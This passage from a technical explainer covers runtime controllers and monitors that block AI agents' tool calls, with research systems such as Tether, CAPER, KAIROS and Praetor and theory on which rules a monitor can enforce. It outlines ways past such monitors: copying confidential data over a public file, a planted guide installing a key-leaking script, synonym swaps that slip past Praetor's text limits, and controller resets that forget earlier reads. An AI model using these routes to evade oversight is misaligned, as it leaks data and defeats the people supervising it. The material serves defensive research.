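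For the office assistant, a sandbox is better than either allowing or blocking every command in the Exposed state. Commands in a sandbox without network access cannot upload anything, so the controller can allow them in both states. As with the file search in the previous section, it can let a command run and then move to Exposed if the command opened a confidential file. However, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that protection is incomplete if the agent can use a helper tool or a communication channel outside the sandbox.

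The difficulty returns when a command has a legitimate reason to use the network. The kernel can detect that a program opened a file, connected to a server and sent some bytes, but not whether those bytes are confidential. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. Both uploads use the same command and make the same kinds of system call, but the controller should allow only the first.

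Their monitor, Tether, handles this by translating system calls into eleven abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and keeping a label for each file. When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report takes on the inventory's label, and a rule permits uploads of public files only. The two-state controller for Rule 1 could also stop the second upload if it watched system calls, because it would move to Exposed when the agent opened the inventory. But it would then block every later upload, even of an unrelated public file, which Tether would still allow. Tether needs more memory to do this because it keeps a label for every file. The number of files has no fixed limit, so the number of possible states has no fixed limit either.

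The labels can't be exact because, as Sistla and colleagues note, it is undecidable in general whether the bytes a program writes derive from a file it read earlier. Tether therefore labels for the worst case. If a program reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the program ignored what it read.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. It blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 17 of the 74, a command such as a search across the whole disk had opened secret files, and Tether treated the agent as having read them. Most of the other false alarms concerned unrequested edits to protected files.

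The perfect score on attacks covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Tether can't trace actions inside databases or background processes, although it can block these entirely. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so a new set of tasks could produce more errors. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content. For example, an agent that inserts malicious code into a file it has permission to edit makes the same system calls as one that fixes a bug.

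The translation from system calls to abstract actions can contain mistakes. Sistla and colleagues had another agent attack an early version of Tether, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. They repaired the gaps this exposed, and no attack succeeded against the third version. The experiment had only ten tasks, so it is limited evidence that no gaps remain.

### Running the command in a disposable copy

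No general method predicts what a command will do, but a system can run the command where it does no lasting damage and inspect the result. Wu and colleagues built CAPER to do this. Before each command, CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records the system calls, and withholds the output from the agent. It then condenses the record, typically from 62.5 kilobytes to 0.9, into a report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reads of credentials. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changed container, so the changes that last are the ones it inspected. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

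The 102 tasks on which CARE made so little difference are a good test of whether this helps. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Wu and colleagues varied what the approving model could see:

| Information for the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
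|---|---|---|
| No approving model | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The predictions came from a language model that had read the command and the files it referred to. They prevented about as much harm as observation did, with a difference of only four tasks. But the approving model remained uncertain and also blocked most of the harmless twins. The comparison gives one measurement of how many harmless actions a checker blocks when it refuses whatever it cannot establish as harmless, and how many of those it allows when it can observe the effects. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without approval, 15.0% with CARE and 6.7% with CAPER.

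CAPER takes about 3.2 seconds to approve a command, about as long as the same model takes without the report. The sandbox adds roughly half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. Saving and restoring can be slower in other systems. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives 10 to 100 milliseconds for a snapshot of the file system and 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for a snapshot of a whole virtual machine. A file-system snapshot restores only files, so programs still running may no longer match what is on the disk.

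A copy of the files helps only if someone properly checks what the command changed. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before any command it considers uncertain but restores it only if the command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong folder without an error, the folder stays deleted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that makes an agent's changes visible and reversible. When Wu and colleagues tested it, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and had to decide for itself whether to undo them. It undid them in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

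Even a careful inspection covers only one execution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool may behave differently at another time or in another environment and that an attacker could exploit this, but they did not test against such an attacker.

Restoring a snapshot also can't bring back anything that has already left the machine. CAPER avoids the problem by switching the network off, but an agent that must send emails or requests needs another solution. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all appear as the same kinds of file and network events. The monitor can release an event, refuse it or defer the decision. It puts a deferred file change into a copy that only the agent sees, and holds a deferred request while the agent continues with a stand-in reply.

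Waiting can reveal what the event was for. In one example, an online guide tells an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Such scripts are common, so the monitor defers judgment on the change. When the agent later saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, which the monitor blocks. A language model or a person then has good reason to discard the script.

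Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine before the monitor releases it, whatever the agent does, as long as the isolation and the monitor work correctly. They do not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right things, because a fallible judge decides the deferred cases. On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused every doubtful event instead of deferring it, agents completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

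Deferral doesn't work when the agent needs the real reply, for example when it looks up a web page. The request must go out before the page can come back, so the monitor has to decide immediately. The opening section gave an example, a request for a web address that contained a paragraph of the contract.

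## Choosing the states and knowing what they leave out

A controller can't apply Rule 1 to an email without a record of what the assistant read earlier, however well it classifies individual calls. Its state is its only record of the past, so its designer has to decide which facts the state will keep, and the controller can't recover any others later.

### From a history to a state

Let h be the history, meaning the calls that the software has executed so far and their results. The designer picks k facts, f₁ to fₖ, each of which is either true or false of any history. The state is the list of answers:

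α(h) = (f₁(h), …, fₖ(h))

A controller that tracks the answers to k yes-or-no questions has at most 2^k states, and often fewer. For example, "has read at least one confidential file" and "has read at least two" give three states instead of four, because the second fact implies the first.

The controller doesn't reread the whole history before each verdict. It computes the new state from the old one and the call a that the software has just executed, so the facts must satisfy

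α(h followed by a) = δ(α(h), a)

This rules out some choices of states. A controller that stores only whether the agent has read at least two confidential files can't update that value after a confidential read, because it has no record of whether there was one before. It also has to store whether the agent has read at least one.

Rule 1 needs a single fact, "has read a confidential file", which is false in Clean and true in Exposed. Here is the resulting machine on a short run:

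| Step | Proposed call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the canteen menu | Clean | allow | Clean |
| 2 | email Lee, a client, about lunch | Clean | allow | Clean |
| 3 | read the draft contract | Clean | allow | Exposed |
| 4 | email a summary to Anna, a colleague | Exposed | allow | Exposed |
| 5 | email the summary to Lee | Exposed | block | Exposed |
| 6 | email Lee about lunch | Exposed | block | Exposed |

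The assistant proposes the same email at steps 2 and 6, but the verdicts differ because it read the contract in between. The controller's state doesn't record which file was read, when the assistant read it or what Anna received, and Rule 1 can be applied without these details. The model retains far more information than the controller does, so its next proposal may well depend on things the state omits. That dependence doesn't affect the verdicts here, but it matters for estimates of how often an agent will cause harm.

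### Two errors from merging histories

The map α merges all histories that have the same answers. Suppose it merges h₁ and h₂, and some call is harmless after h₁ but breaks the rule after h₂. The controller is in the same state after both histories, so it must give the call the same verdict. Blocking the call stops a harmless action after h₁, while allowing it lets a harmful one through after h₂. A better predicate for the call can't help, because the two cases differ only in their histories.

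A harmful action gets through if the company resets the controller to Clean for every new request while the agent's conversation continues. For example, an employee asks the assistant to summarize the draft contract in the morning and to email Lee a project update in the afternoon. The contract is still in the model's context, but the controller is back in Clean, as if the assistant had never read it. The controller therefore allows the email, which breaks Rule 1 and may well quote the contract.

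Rule 2, the cap of 500 euros a day for each recipient, illustrates the opposite error. Suppose the controller stores only whether the assistant has paid Lee today. Its state is then the same whether Lee has received 50 euros or 450. A further transfer of 100 euros would break the cap only in the second case, but a controller that must never allow a breach has to refuse it in both. It also has to refuse any further payment to Lee that day, because he may already have received the full 500.

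To be sound, a controller must allow a call in a given state only if the call is harmless after every history that leads to that state. It can therefore refuse a call that is harmless after the history that actually occurred. Some histories can be merged without causing such refusals. Under Rule 1, for example, the order in which the assistant read the contract and the salary list doesn't change the verdict on any later call. In general, two histories can share a state without causing extra refusals exactly when every possible continuation would get the same verdicts after both. This is the counterpart for histories of the merging test for calls.

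### Where Rule 2 outgrows a fixed number of states

We can use this condition to count the states that Rule 2 needs. Suppose Lee has received s euros today in one history and t euros in another, where s is less than t and neither exceeds 500. A further transfer of 500 − s euros stays within the cap after the first history but exceeds it after the second. Each total therefore needs its own state, and there are 501 possible totals in whole euros, from 0 to 500.

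With ten approved recipients, any combination of totals can occur, which gives 501^10 or about 10^27 states. Nobody could write out a table that large, but a computer can easily run the machine, since ten numbers up to 500 fit into 90 bits of memory. With an unlimited number of recipients, the machine is no longer finite-state, because enough recipients will produce more combinations than any fixed number of states. A finite-state controller must then put two histories that need different verdicts in the same state, and it makes one of the two errors.

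Engineers deal with this by keeping a small number of states and adding memory for data. A register stores a value from a call, such as a name, so that the controller can compare it with values in later calls. Suppose the company relaxes Rule 1 and lets the assistant write to a client after reading that client's own confidential files. A controller without registers needs a separate state for each client. One register and three states do the same job for any number of clients:

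- In Clean, the controller allows all email. When the assistant reads a confidential file, the controller stores the client's name in the register and moves to One Client.
- In One Client, it allows outside email only to the client in the register. If the assistant reads a confidential file about anyone else, it moves to Closed.
- In Closed, it blocks all outside email, since a message to either client could contain the other's information.

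*Sapien*, the policy engine that checks each call against allowed sequences, has memory of this kind. It pairs each state of its automaton with the variables bound along the path to it, which hold records of completed calls. Two runs can therefore reach the same state and still be allowed different calls. The engine tracks all the pairs that fit the run so far and denies any call that matches none of them.

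Registers alone can't add up payments, so Ray combines them with counters, one for each key. For Rule 2, the key consists of a recipient and a day, and the test on a transfer of v euros is

spent(recipient, day) + v ≤ 500

A counter starts at zero when its key first appears, so the controller stores entries only for people the assistant has paid. The date has to come from a clock the company trusts, because a model that could choose the date could reset every allowance.

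Unlimited memory makes a rule harder to check before use. One useful check is whether the rule can ever block anything, since a rule that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray shows that this can be decided for caps such as Rule 2, even with unlimited recipients. No test on a payment to Lee depends on another recipient's total, so any sequence of proposed payments that would break the cap for Lee would still break it with everyone else's payments removed. We therefore need to examine only one recipient. All totals above 500 break the cap, so they count as one value, which leaves 502 values to search.

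This shortcut works only if the counters never go down and each test compares a single counter with a fixed number. If a rule can use two general counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, Ray proves that no procedure can always determine whether the rule ever blocks anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the question includes the halting problem from the previous section. The controller can still enforce such a rule one call at a time, but the rule's author can't rely on an automatic check beforehand. Ray's positive result can stop covering a rule after a seemingly harmless change, such as letting a refund from Lee restore his allowance, because his counter would then have to go down.

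### Ashby's objection

The law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is an older and more general argument against using a small controller for a system with unlimited behaviour. Variety here means the number of different possibilities. In one of Ashby's examples, a press photographer has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out equally well.

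Ashby derives the law from a game between a source of disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, and R sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome. This is his first table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome a by replying β to 1, α to 2 and γ to 3. It needs all three replies because no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep the same outcome in a new row, R has to choose a new column, and once it has used every column, the next row brings a new outcome. With r rows and c columns, there are therefore at least r/c different outcomes. In Ashby's words, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D". On a logarithmic scale, the bound is V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's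 replies.

The disturbances here are the calls the model proposes, and the controller has two replies, allow and block. With 10,000 possible calls, the formula gives at least 5,000 outcomes, and with unlimited calls the number of outcomes has no limit. This seems to imply that no finite controller can keep an agent under control.

But the formula holds only if no outcome repeats within a column, and every entry in the "block" column is the same, because a blocked call has no effect outside the agent, whatever the model proposes. Ashby at first left out tables with repeated outcomes because they make R's game too easy, and he later corrected the formula for them. If each outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(k × c). With 10,000 calls that all end in "nothing happens" when blocked, k is 10,000 and the minimum is one half. Since there is always at least one outcome,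 the corrected formula places no limit on the controller.

Ashby also allows a regulator to let things vary, as long as it keeps a few essential variables within the states classed as acceptable. Only distinctions that affect whether it does so matter. A mouse that escapes from a cat has survived, whatever posture it ends up in. Likewise, under Rule 1, it doesn't matter which of countless possible emails the assistant sends to its colleagues.

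Ashby describes two extreme forms of defence. A tortoise's shell makes bites and blows of every kind negligible without any information about them, while a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each attack with a matching parry. Refusing a call works like the shell. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, makes a similar objection to the law, using the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by varying how much it moves at random. However, the page claims only that these movements are "normally sufficient", and a sound controller must work against every proposal, including an attacker's.

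The reply to Ashby's objection therefore works for safety, at least where doing nothing is acceptable, but it is much weaker for usefulness. If the company also wants harmless emails to go out, the controller can't block everything and has to distinguish harmless calls from harmful ones. Ashby also argues that a regulator can't achieve more than its capacity as a channel of communication allows. The controller only outputs yes or no, but it needs enough information to make every distinction the rule requires. Rule 1 requires one fact about the past and a correct test of the call. Rule 2 requires a running total for each recipient, which is why the number of states grew without limit. The variety the controller needs thus depends on the rule, not on how many different calls the model can write.

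Even if the controller makes all these distinctions correctly, blocking a call can itself cause harm. If the rent is due tonight and the controller blocks the transfer, the company pays late. Ray's proofs exclude such harm by assuming that a blocked call has no external effect. The controller also can't produce the useful action that should replace a blocked one, because it can only choose among the calls that the model proposes.

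### Machines learned from logs

A designer can have a program derive the states from records of what the agent has done, instead of choosing them by hand. Cho and colleagues learned machines of 7 to 43 states from such logs and tested them on runs held back from training. They measured replay fitness, which is the share of steps in a run for which the machine has a transition, averaged over all runs. It was at least 0.997 on all twelve datasets.

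The program first builds a tree in which runs share a branch until their activities differ. For 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, Cho and colleagues report that this tree has 59,510 states. Merging the states that follow the same activity leaves 25. The program also drops most transitions that occurred only once.

The method always produces one state for each activity plus a starting state, so the small number of states is less informative than it seems. A machine with 43 states means that the logs contained 42 kinds of activity, however complicated the agent's behaviour was. Cho and colleagues called the machines "provably minimal" in their abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, but they dropped this claim in their August version and called the machines compact.

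The transitions are better evidence of regular behaviour. With 25 states and 24 activities, the SWE-agent machine could have had 600 transitions, but Cho and colleagues report 51. When they shuffled the order of activities in real runs, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs on the eight datasets tested. So the agents follow a limited set of patterns, which the machines capture.

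Regular behaviour can still be harmful, and in the same datasets replay fitness had little to do with success. In the SWE-agent data, 84.3% of runs failed at their task, yet the machine replayed held-out runs with a fitness of 0.999. Fitness did no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. Failing at a task is different from breaking a safety rule, but a violation that followed a familiar pattern would not lower the score either. Suppose the office assistant's logs contain many runs in which it read the canteen menu and then emailed a client. A run in which it reads the draft contract and then emails the client would replay perfectly, because it consists of the same two activities, `read_file` and `send_email`.

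The logs also contain no examples of what the agent must not do. A machine with a single state that permits every activity has perfect replay fitness on any log. EDSM, one of the methods that Cho and colleagues used for comparison, reduced the logs to one state. They cite a 1967 theorem by Gold on the general problem that observed examples alone are not enough to identify the process that produced them. Their own machines are much stricter, but they sometimes accept a run with a missing step. When Cho and colleagues deleted one activity from a real run, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset, with the lowest rate for telecom customer service. If the missing step is an identity check, the machine may accept a run that it should have stopped.

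Replay fitness can also be too low for harmless behaviour. If the company gives the assistant a new task, the first run may contain transitions that aren't in any log. A controller built from the logs would block that run.

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, used a learned machine as an actual controller. The system, called Praetor, learns only from runs that someone has verified as benign. Its state consists of the latest tool and the three before it, so 15 tools allow up to 15^4 = 50,625 states, of which 450 remained after Praetor removed those with too few observations. Each transition also carries limits on the arguments, learned from the same runs:

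- A number must lie within the observed range, widened by 5% of the value at each end.
- An argument with a fixed set of options must have a value from the logs.
- Free text must be close in meaning to the logged text, as measured by a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers.
- Sensitive arguments such as file paths must match a logged value exactly.

Praetor blocks any call without a matching transition and stays in its current state. In one of Dang's examples, a customer-service agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If an attacker's text causes the agent to try to send an email directly after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because that transition never occurred in the logs.

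Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents with tools. On average, 5.6% of attacks succeeded across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with a fixed workflow, the figure was 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, a checker that examines each call by itself. Praetor caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail and added 2.2 milliseconds per call. These are good results for agents with narrow, repetitive tasks, the only kind Dang designed Praetor for. Agents with open-ended tasks would produce more varied sequences of calls, so Praetor would wrongly refuse more often.

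Another experiment separates the effect of restricting the order of calls from that of limiting their arguments. Dang created 1,000 test runs by attaching data-stealing attacks to the beginnings of harmless runs, and only 14 followed a permitted order. The limits on arguments stopped all 14, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attacks' success rate extends to 23.2%. Attackers got past the limits on free text in 18% of cases by replacing words with synonyms, and Dang concludes that the defence depends mainly on exact lists of permitted values.

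Praetor is sound in Dang's sense if it blocks everything outside the learned profile, but that is different from enforcing a rule the company has written. Its 450 states record only the names of tools, so the next email faces the same limits whether the assistant has just read the menu or the contract. After four more calls, even the name `read_file` may have dropped out of the state. The two-state machine, by contrast, keeps a record of a confidential read indefinitely. Praetor could block the assistant from opening the contract because its path is not in the logs, but then the assistant couldn't summarise it.

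The company can run both machines side by side and execute a call only if both allow it. The combined controller needs at most 900 states, one for each pair. The learned machine can only block more calls, so Rule 1 remains enforced even if a careless reviewer accepted a leak as benign or an attacker tampered with the logs, though the company would then lose some protection against unusual behaviour. The company also has to tolerate either machine blocking harmless calls, and it has to update the learned one whenever the assistant's work changes. Praetor collects blocked calls that a person has approved and adds them to the profile in a scheduled update, for example overnight.

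## Which rules the controller can enforce

A controller that only allows or blocks calls can't enforce every rule a company might write, even if it sorts every call correctly and has all the states it needs. For example, it can't exactly enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" or "no email reveals anything about the contract." It can enforce Rule 1, which forbids sending anything outside after a confidential read, and, with counters, Rule 2, the daily cap on payments.

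### Why blocking enforces only safety properties

Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only stop it. The limits of such a monitor restrict the rules it can enforce:

- The monitor sees only the run that is actually happening. The rule therefore has to be one that each run passes or fails by itself, whatever other runs were possible. Schneider calls such a rule a property.
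- The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it, even if some continuation would have put things right, because the program might end first. All continuations of an unacceptable run therefore count as unacceptable too.
- The monitor can only act after a finite number of steps, so every run that breaks the rule must become unacceptable at some finite point.

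A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property. Formally, let σ be a run, which may be infinite because a service like the office assistant has no planned end, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A rule P is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks P, there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ also breaks P. In other words, every violation is evident after finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can undo it.

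A controller can't enforce any more rules by refusing a call instead of ending the program. Schneider notes that monitors able to either stop a program or notify it of a refusal can enforce the same rules as monitors that can only stop it.

Rules 1 and 2 are safety properties, since no later action can recall an email or undo the fact that Lee received more than 500 euros in a day. "Authenticate before access" is also a safety property. Ray describes a machine for it with a flag that records whether someone has authenticated and a register that stores that person's name. The machine blocks an access request if the flag is unset or the requester's name differs from the stored one. Schneider points out that several monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the company can build and test a separate machine for each rule.

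### Rules that require something to happen

No finite run can break the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. Even after a week without a confirmation, one may still arrive. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) defines a liveness property as a rule that any finite run can still satisfy if it continues in the right way. The paper also cites a result that every property combines one safety property with one liveness property. For example, in the rule "pay only approved suppliers, and obtain a confirmation for every payment", the first half is a safety property, which the controller can enforce, and the second is a liveness property, which it can't.

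The controller can't enforce the liveness half either before or after the payment. If it blocks a payment that would have been followed by a confirmation, it blocks acceptable behaviour. Once the payment has gone out, refusing other calls won't produce the confirmation.

The company can often replace such a rule with a related safety property. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except provide the service. This doesn't guarantee the service, because the seller can stop doing anything at all. A similar rule for the office assistant would be "make no new transfer until the last one is confirmed", which leaves at most one unconfirmed payment at any time.

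A deadline also turns the rule into a safety property. If every payment needs a confirmation within 24 hours, a violation is visible as soon as the 24 hours are over. The controller still can't enforce this rule, because it would have to stop time from passing.

### Holding actions back

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that must either accept an action at once or stop it. Ligatti and colleagues studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton. At each step, it either suppresses the action the program attempts or inserts an action of its own. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and then suppressing the original. It can also suppress a series of actions while the program continues as if they had succeeded, then carry them out later if the series turns out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

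An edit automaton can enforce the rule about confirmations by holding each payment until the confirmation comes and then releasing both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds. Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique works for every "infinite renewal property", provided that the property permits doing nothing and a program can decide whether a finite run complies. An infinite run complies with such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply. For example, a run that alternates between payments and confirmations complies after every confirmation, so the automaton can always eventually release what it has held. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

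Overlapping payments can defeat even an edit automaton. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always starts a new payment before the previous confirmation arrives:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

A confirmation follows every payment, so the run complies. But after the first payment, at least one payment is always awaiting confirmation, so the monitor never reaches a point where everything it holds is acceptable. It has to hold the actions forever unless it may reorder them. Ligatti and colleagues make this point with a program that opens and closes resources.

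Edit automata also depend on the monitor being able to hold back an action without affecting what happens next. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, because nobody replies to an email that was never sent. The same problem can arise with payments. If "confirmation" means that an employee approves the amount, the controller can hold the transfer until then, but the company could also forbid transfers without prior approval, which is a safety property. If it means that the supplier acknowledges receiving the money, the confirmation can't arrive while the controller is holding the payment.

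Ray uses the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment to show what a controller loses when it can't undo actions. A gate, Ray's term for a controller that decides on each action before it happens, must allow or block a payment when the model proposes it. A transparent gate can't alter a compliant run, so it must allow the payment if a confirmation will follow. A run in which no confirmation ever comes looks the same at that moment, so the gate allows that payment too, can't take it back, and the rule is broken. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because that would also alter the compliant run.

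*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore classifies actions by what a monitor can do with them. The monitor can prevent and insert some actions, such as opening a file. It can prevent an email but can't insert one that the program didn't request. It can insert a delay before handling a request but can't remove a delay that the program causes. It can only observe other events. In these terms, Schneider's monitor can prevent every action but insert none, while the edit automaton can prevent and insert every action. A controller for an agent can refuse an email that the model wrote but can't write the one that the model should have sent, so it is much closer to Schneider's monitor.

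### Exactly which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not that it can enforce all of them. Ray's main theorem gives an exact answer for gates that can refuse any action. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to its yes-or-no questions, such as whether a file is confidential. A finite history is good if at least one acceptable run begins with it. Leaving aside a rule that no run satisfies, a gate can enforce a rule both soundly and transparently if and only if

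1. the rule is a safety property, and
2. a machine of the same kind as the gate can recognise the good histories.

These conditions are sufficient because the gate can run the recognising machine alongside the agent and block exactly those calls that would make the history bad. The history therefore stays good, so the gate is sound. A compliant run never contains such a call, so the gate is also transparent.

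For the converse, suppose a gate is sound and transparent but the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x breaks the rule even though every finite beginning of x is good. Suppose the model proposes the actions of x in order. At each step, the actions proposed so far, including the current one, are also the beginning of some compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the current action. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness, so the rule must be a safety property. The histories that the gate allows unchanged are then exactly the good ones, so the gate's own machine recognises them.

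Ray states the theorem for machines with registers and counters, but the same argument works for machines with a fixed number of states. So if the action classes are correct, a finite-state controller can enforce exactly those safety properties whose good histories a finite-state machine can recognise. Rule 1 is one of these. Rule 2 is also a safety property, but it needs a gate with counters if the number of recipients is unlimited.

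Some additions to the gate don't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Ray shows that random decisions don't enlarge it if the gate must be sound with certainty. Replacing a refused call with a different one doesn't either, though it can save useful work. For example, the gate could reduce a transfer of 200 euros to the 100 that remain under the cap. The same result covers asking a person only if that person never approves a call that breaks the rule. It is a strong assumption that answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?" are correct, and Ray treats fallible answers separately, with statistical methods.

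### Events the controller cannot block

A rule can also depend on events that the model doesn't propose and the controller can't refuse. For example, time passes, an administrator changes someone's permissions, or a mail server delivers a message it accepted an hour ago. Supervisory control theory deals with such events. Its main early paper is Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), and its early applications included factories and communication networks.

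The theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which may occur whenever the system is in a state that makes them possible. The supervisor watches the sequence of events and disables some controllable events at each point. Let L be the set of all histories that can occur and K the set of histories that the supervisor permits, including all their beginnings. The supervisor can keep the system within K only if, for every history h in K and every uncontrollable event u,

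if h followed by u is in L, then h followed by u is in K.

Any uncontrollable event that is possible after a permitted history h must also be permitted. If this condition fails for some h, the supervisor must prevent the system from reaching h.

Suppose the office assistant gets a new tool, `schedule_email(to, body, time)`. The mail server holds at most one scheduled email, sends it at the chosen time and notifies the controller, which can't stop it. In the morning, the assistant schedules an email to Lee for three o'clock, and at two it proposes to read the draft contract. The original table for Rule 1 allows confidential reads in every state, so the controller would allow this one. An hour later, the server would send an email outside the company after a confidential read, which breaks Rule 1. The controller's last chance to prevent this is at two o'clock, when it can still block the read.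 It needs a third state to do so:

| State | Schedule an outside email | Read a confidential file | Server sends the waiting email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | allow, go to Waiting | allow, go to Exposed | cannot happen |
| Waiting | block, the queue is full | block, stay | go to Clean |
| Exposed | block, stay | allow, stay | cannot happen |

The controller still allows immediate outside emails in Clean and Waiting and blocks them in Exposed. The table has no state in which an email is waiting and the assistant has read a confidential file. In that situation the assistant would not yet have broken Rule 1, but the controller could no longer prevent a violation.

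Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* gives a procedure that finds such situations automatically. It starts with every history the rule permits and removes those after which an uncontrollable event could lead outside the permitted set. It repeats this with the smaller set until nothing changes. For finite-state machines, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds.

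In the example, one round is enough. But suppose the software also puts incoming mail, some of it confidential, into the model's context. Reading is then partly uncontrollable, because a confidential message can arrive while an email is waiting. The second round therefore removes Waiting too, and the controller has to block all scheduling of outside emails from the start. If the procedure removes the starting state, no controller can enforce the rule.

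The result is the least restrictive controller possible. If two sets of histories both satisfy the condition, so does their union, because any history in the union belongs to one of the two sets, and that set contains its uncontrollable continuations. The union of all the sets that satisfy the condition is therefore the largest such set. Wonham and colleagues report that the computation takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that this number can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. For example, ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states.

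When the supervisor can't observe every event, there may be no single least restrictive solution. For example, if the mail server didn't report when it sent the waiting email, the controller would need a trusted clock and the scheduled time, or it would have to block confidential reads indefinitely.

An email that the assistant wrote in the morning can't quote a contract it hadn't read, so blocking the read at two o'clock may seem excessive. The company could change Rule 1 to count an email as sent when the assistant schedules it. The controller can refuse the scheduling, so it would no longer need to block the later read. But this change would be a mistake if the server picks up attachments only when it sends the email, because the assistant could read the contract at two and copy it into the attached file before three. Letting the controller stop queued emails would work whenever the server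 picks up attachments, because it would make sending a controllable event.

In the Waiting state, the assistant only has to wait for the email to go out before it can read the contract. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a general test for dead ends. We mark the histories that complete a task, then check whether every history can still continue to a marked one. Under Rule 1, the task "read the contract and email the client a summary" fails this test because the assistant can never complete it after reading the contract.

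Security researchers arrived at a similar condition later. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time.

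Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the rule about logins. It can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can refuse any login that comes too early. The rule about deliveries is violated at the fourth clock tick without a delivery, and the monitor can't refuse a tick. The 24-hour deadline for confirming a payment is unenforceable for the same reason. Schneider had already noted this problem with deadlines, and that a limit on the number of steps is different because a monitor can stop a program from taking steps.

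Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: every violation results from an action the monitor can prevent, a program can decide which finite histories are acceptable, and the rule permits doing nothing. The company can use these conditions to check whether a controller can enforce the rule as written. If it can't, Wonham and Ramadge's method finds the largest part of the rule that the controller can enforce.

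### Checking rules before use

The condition on unpreventable events is easy to check for a finite-state machine with at most one transition for each state and input, because we only have to look for a permitted state from which such an event leads to a violation. Basin and colleagues show that the general problem for finite automata, which may have several transitions for the same input, is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the automaton, but the time may grow exponentially. If the rule needs an automaton with a stack, no procedure can give the answer in every case. One of their examples is a rule that a system must undo its actions in reverse order after a failure.

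Ray's results on rules with counters address the simpler question of whether a rule can ever block anything. As the previous section explained, no procedure can answer it for every rule with two counters that can go down and be tested for zero, but a procedure can answer it for caps such as Rule 2.

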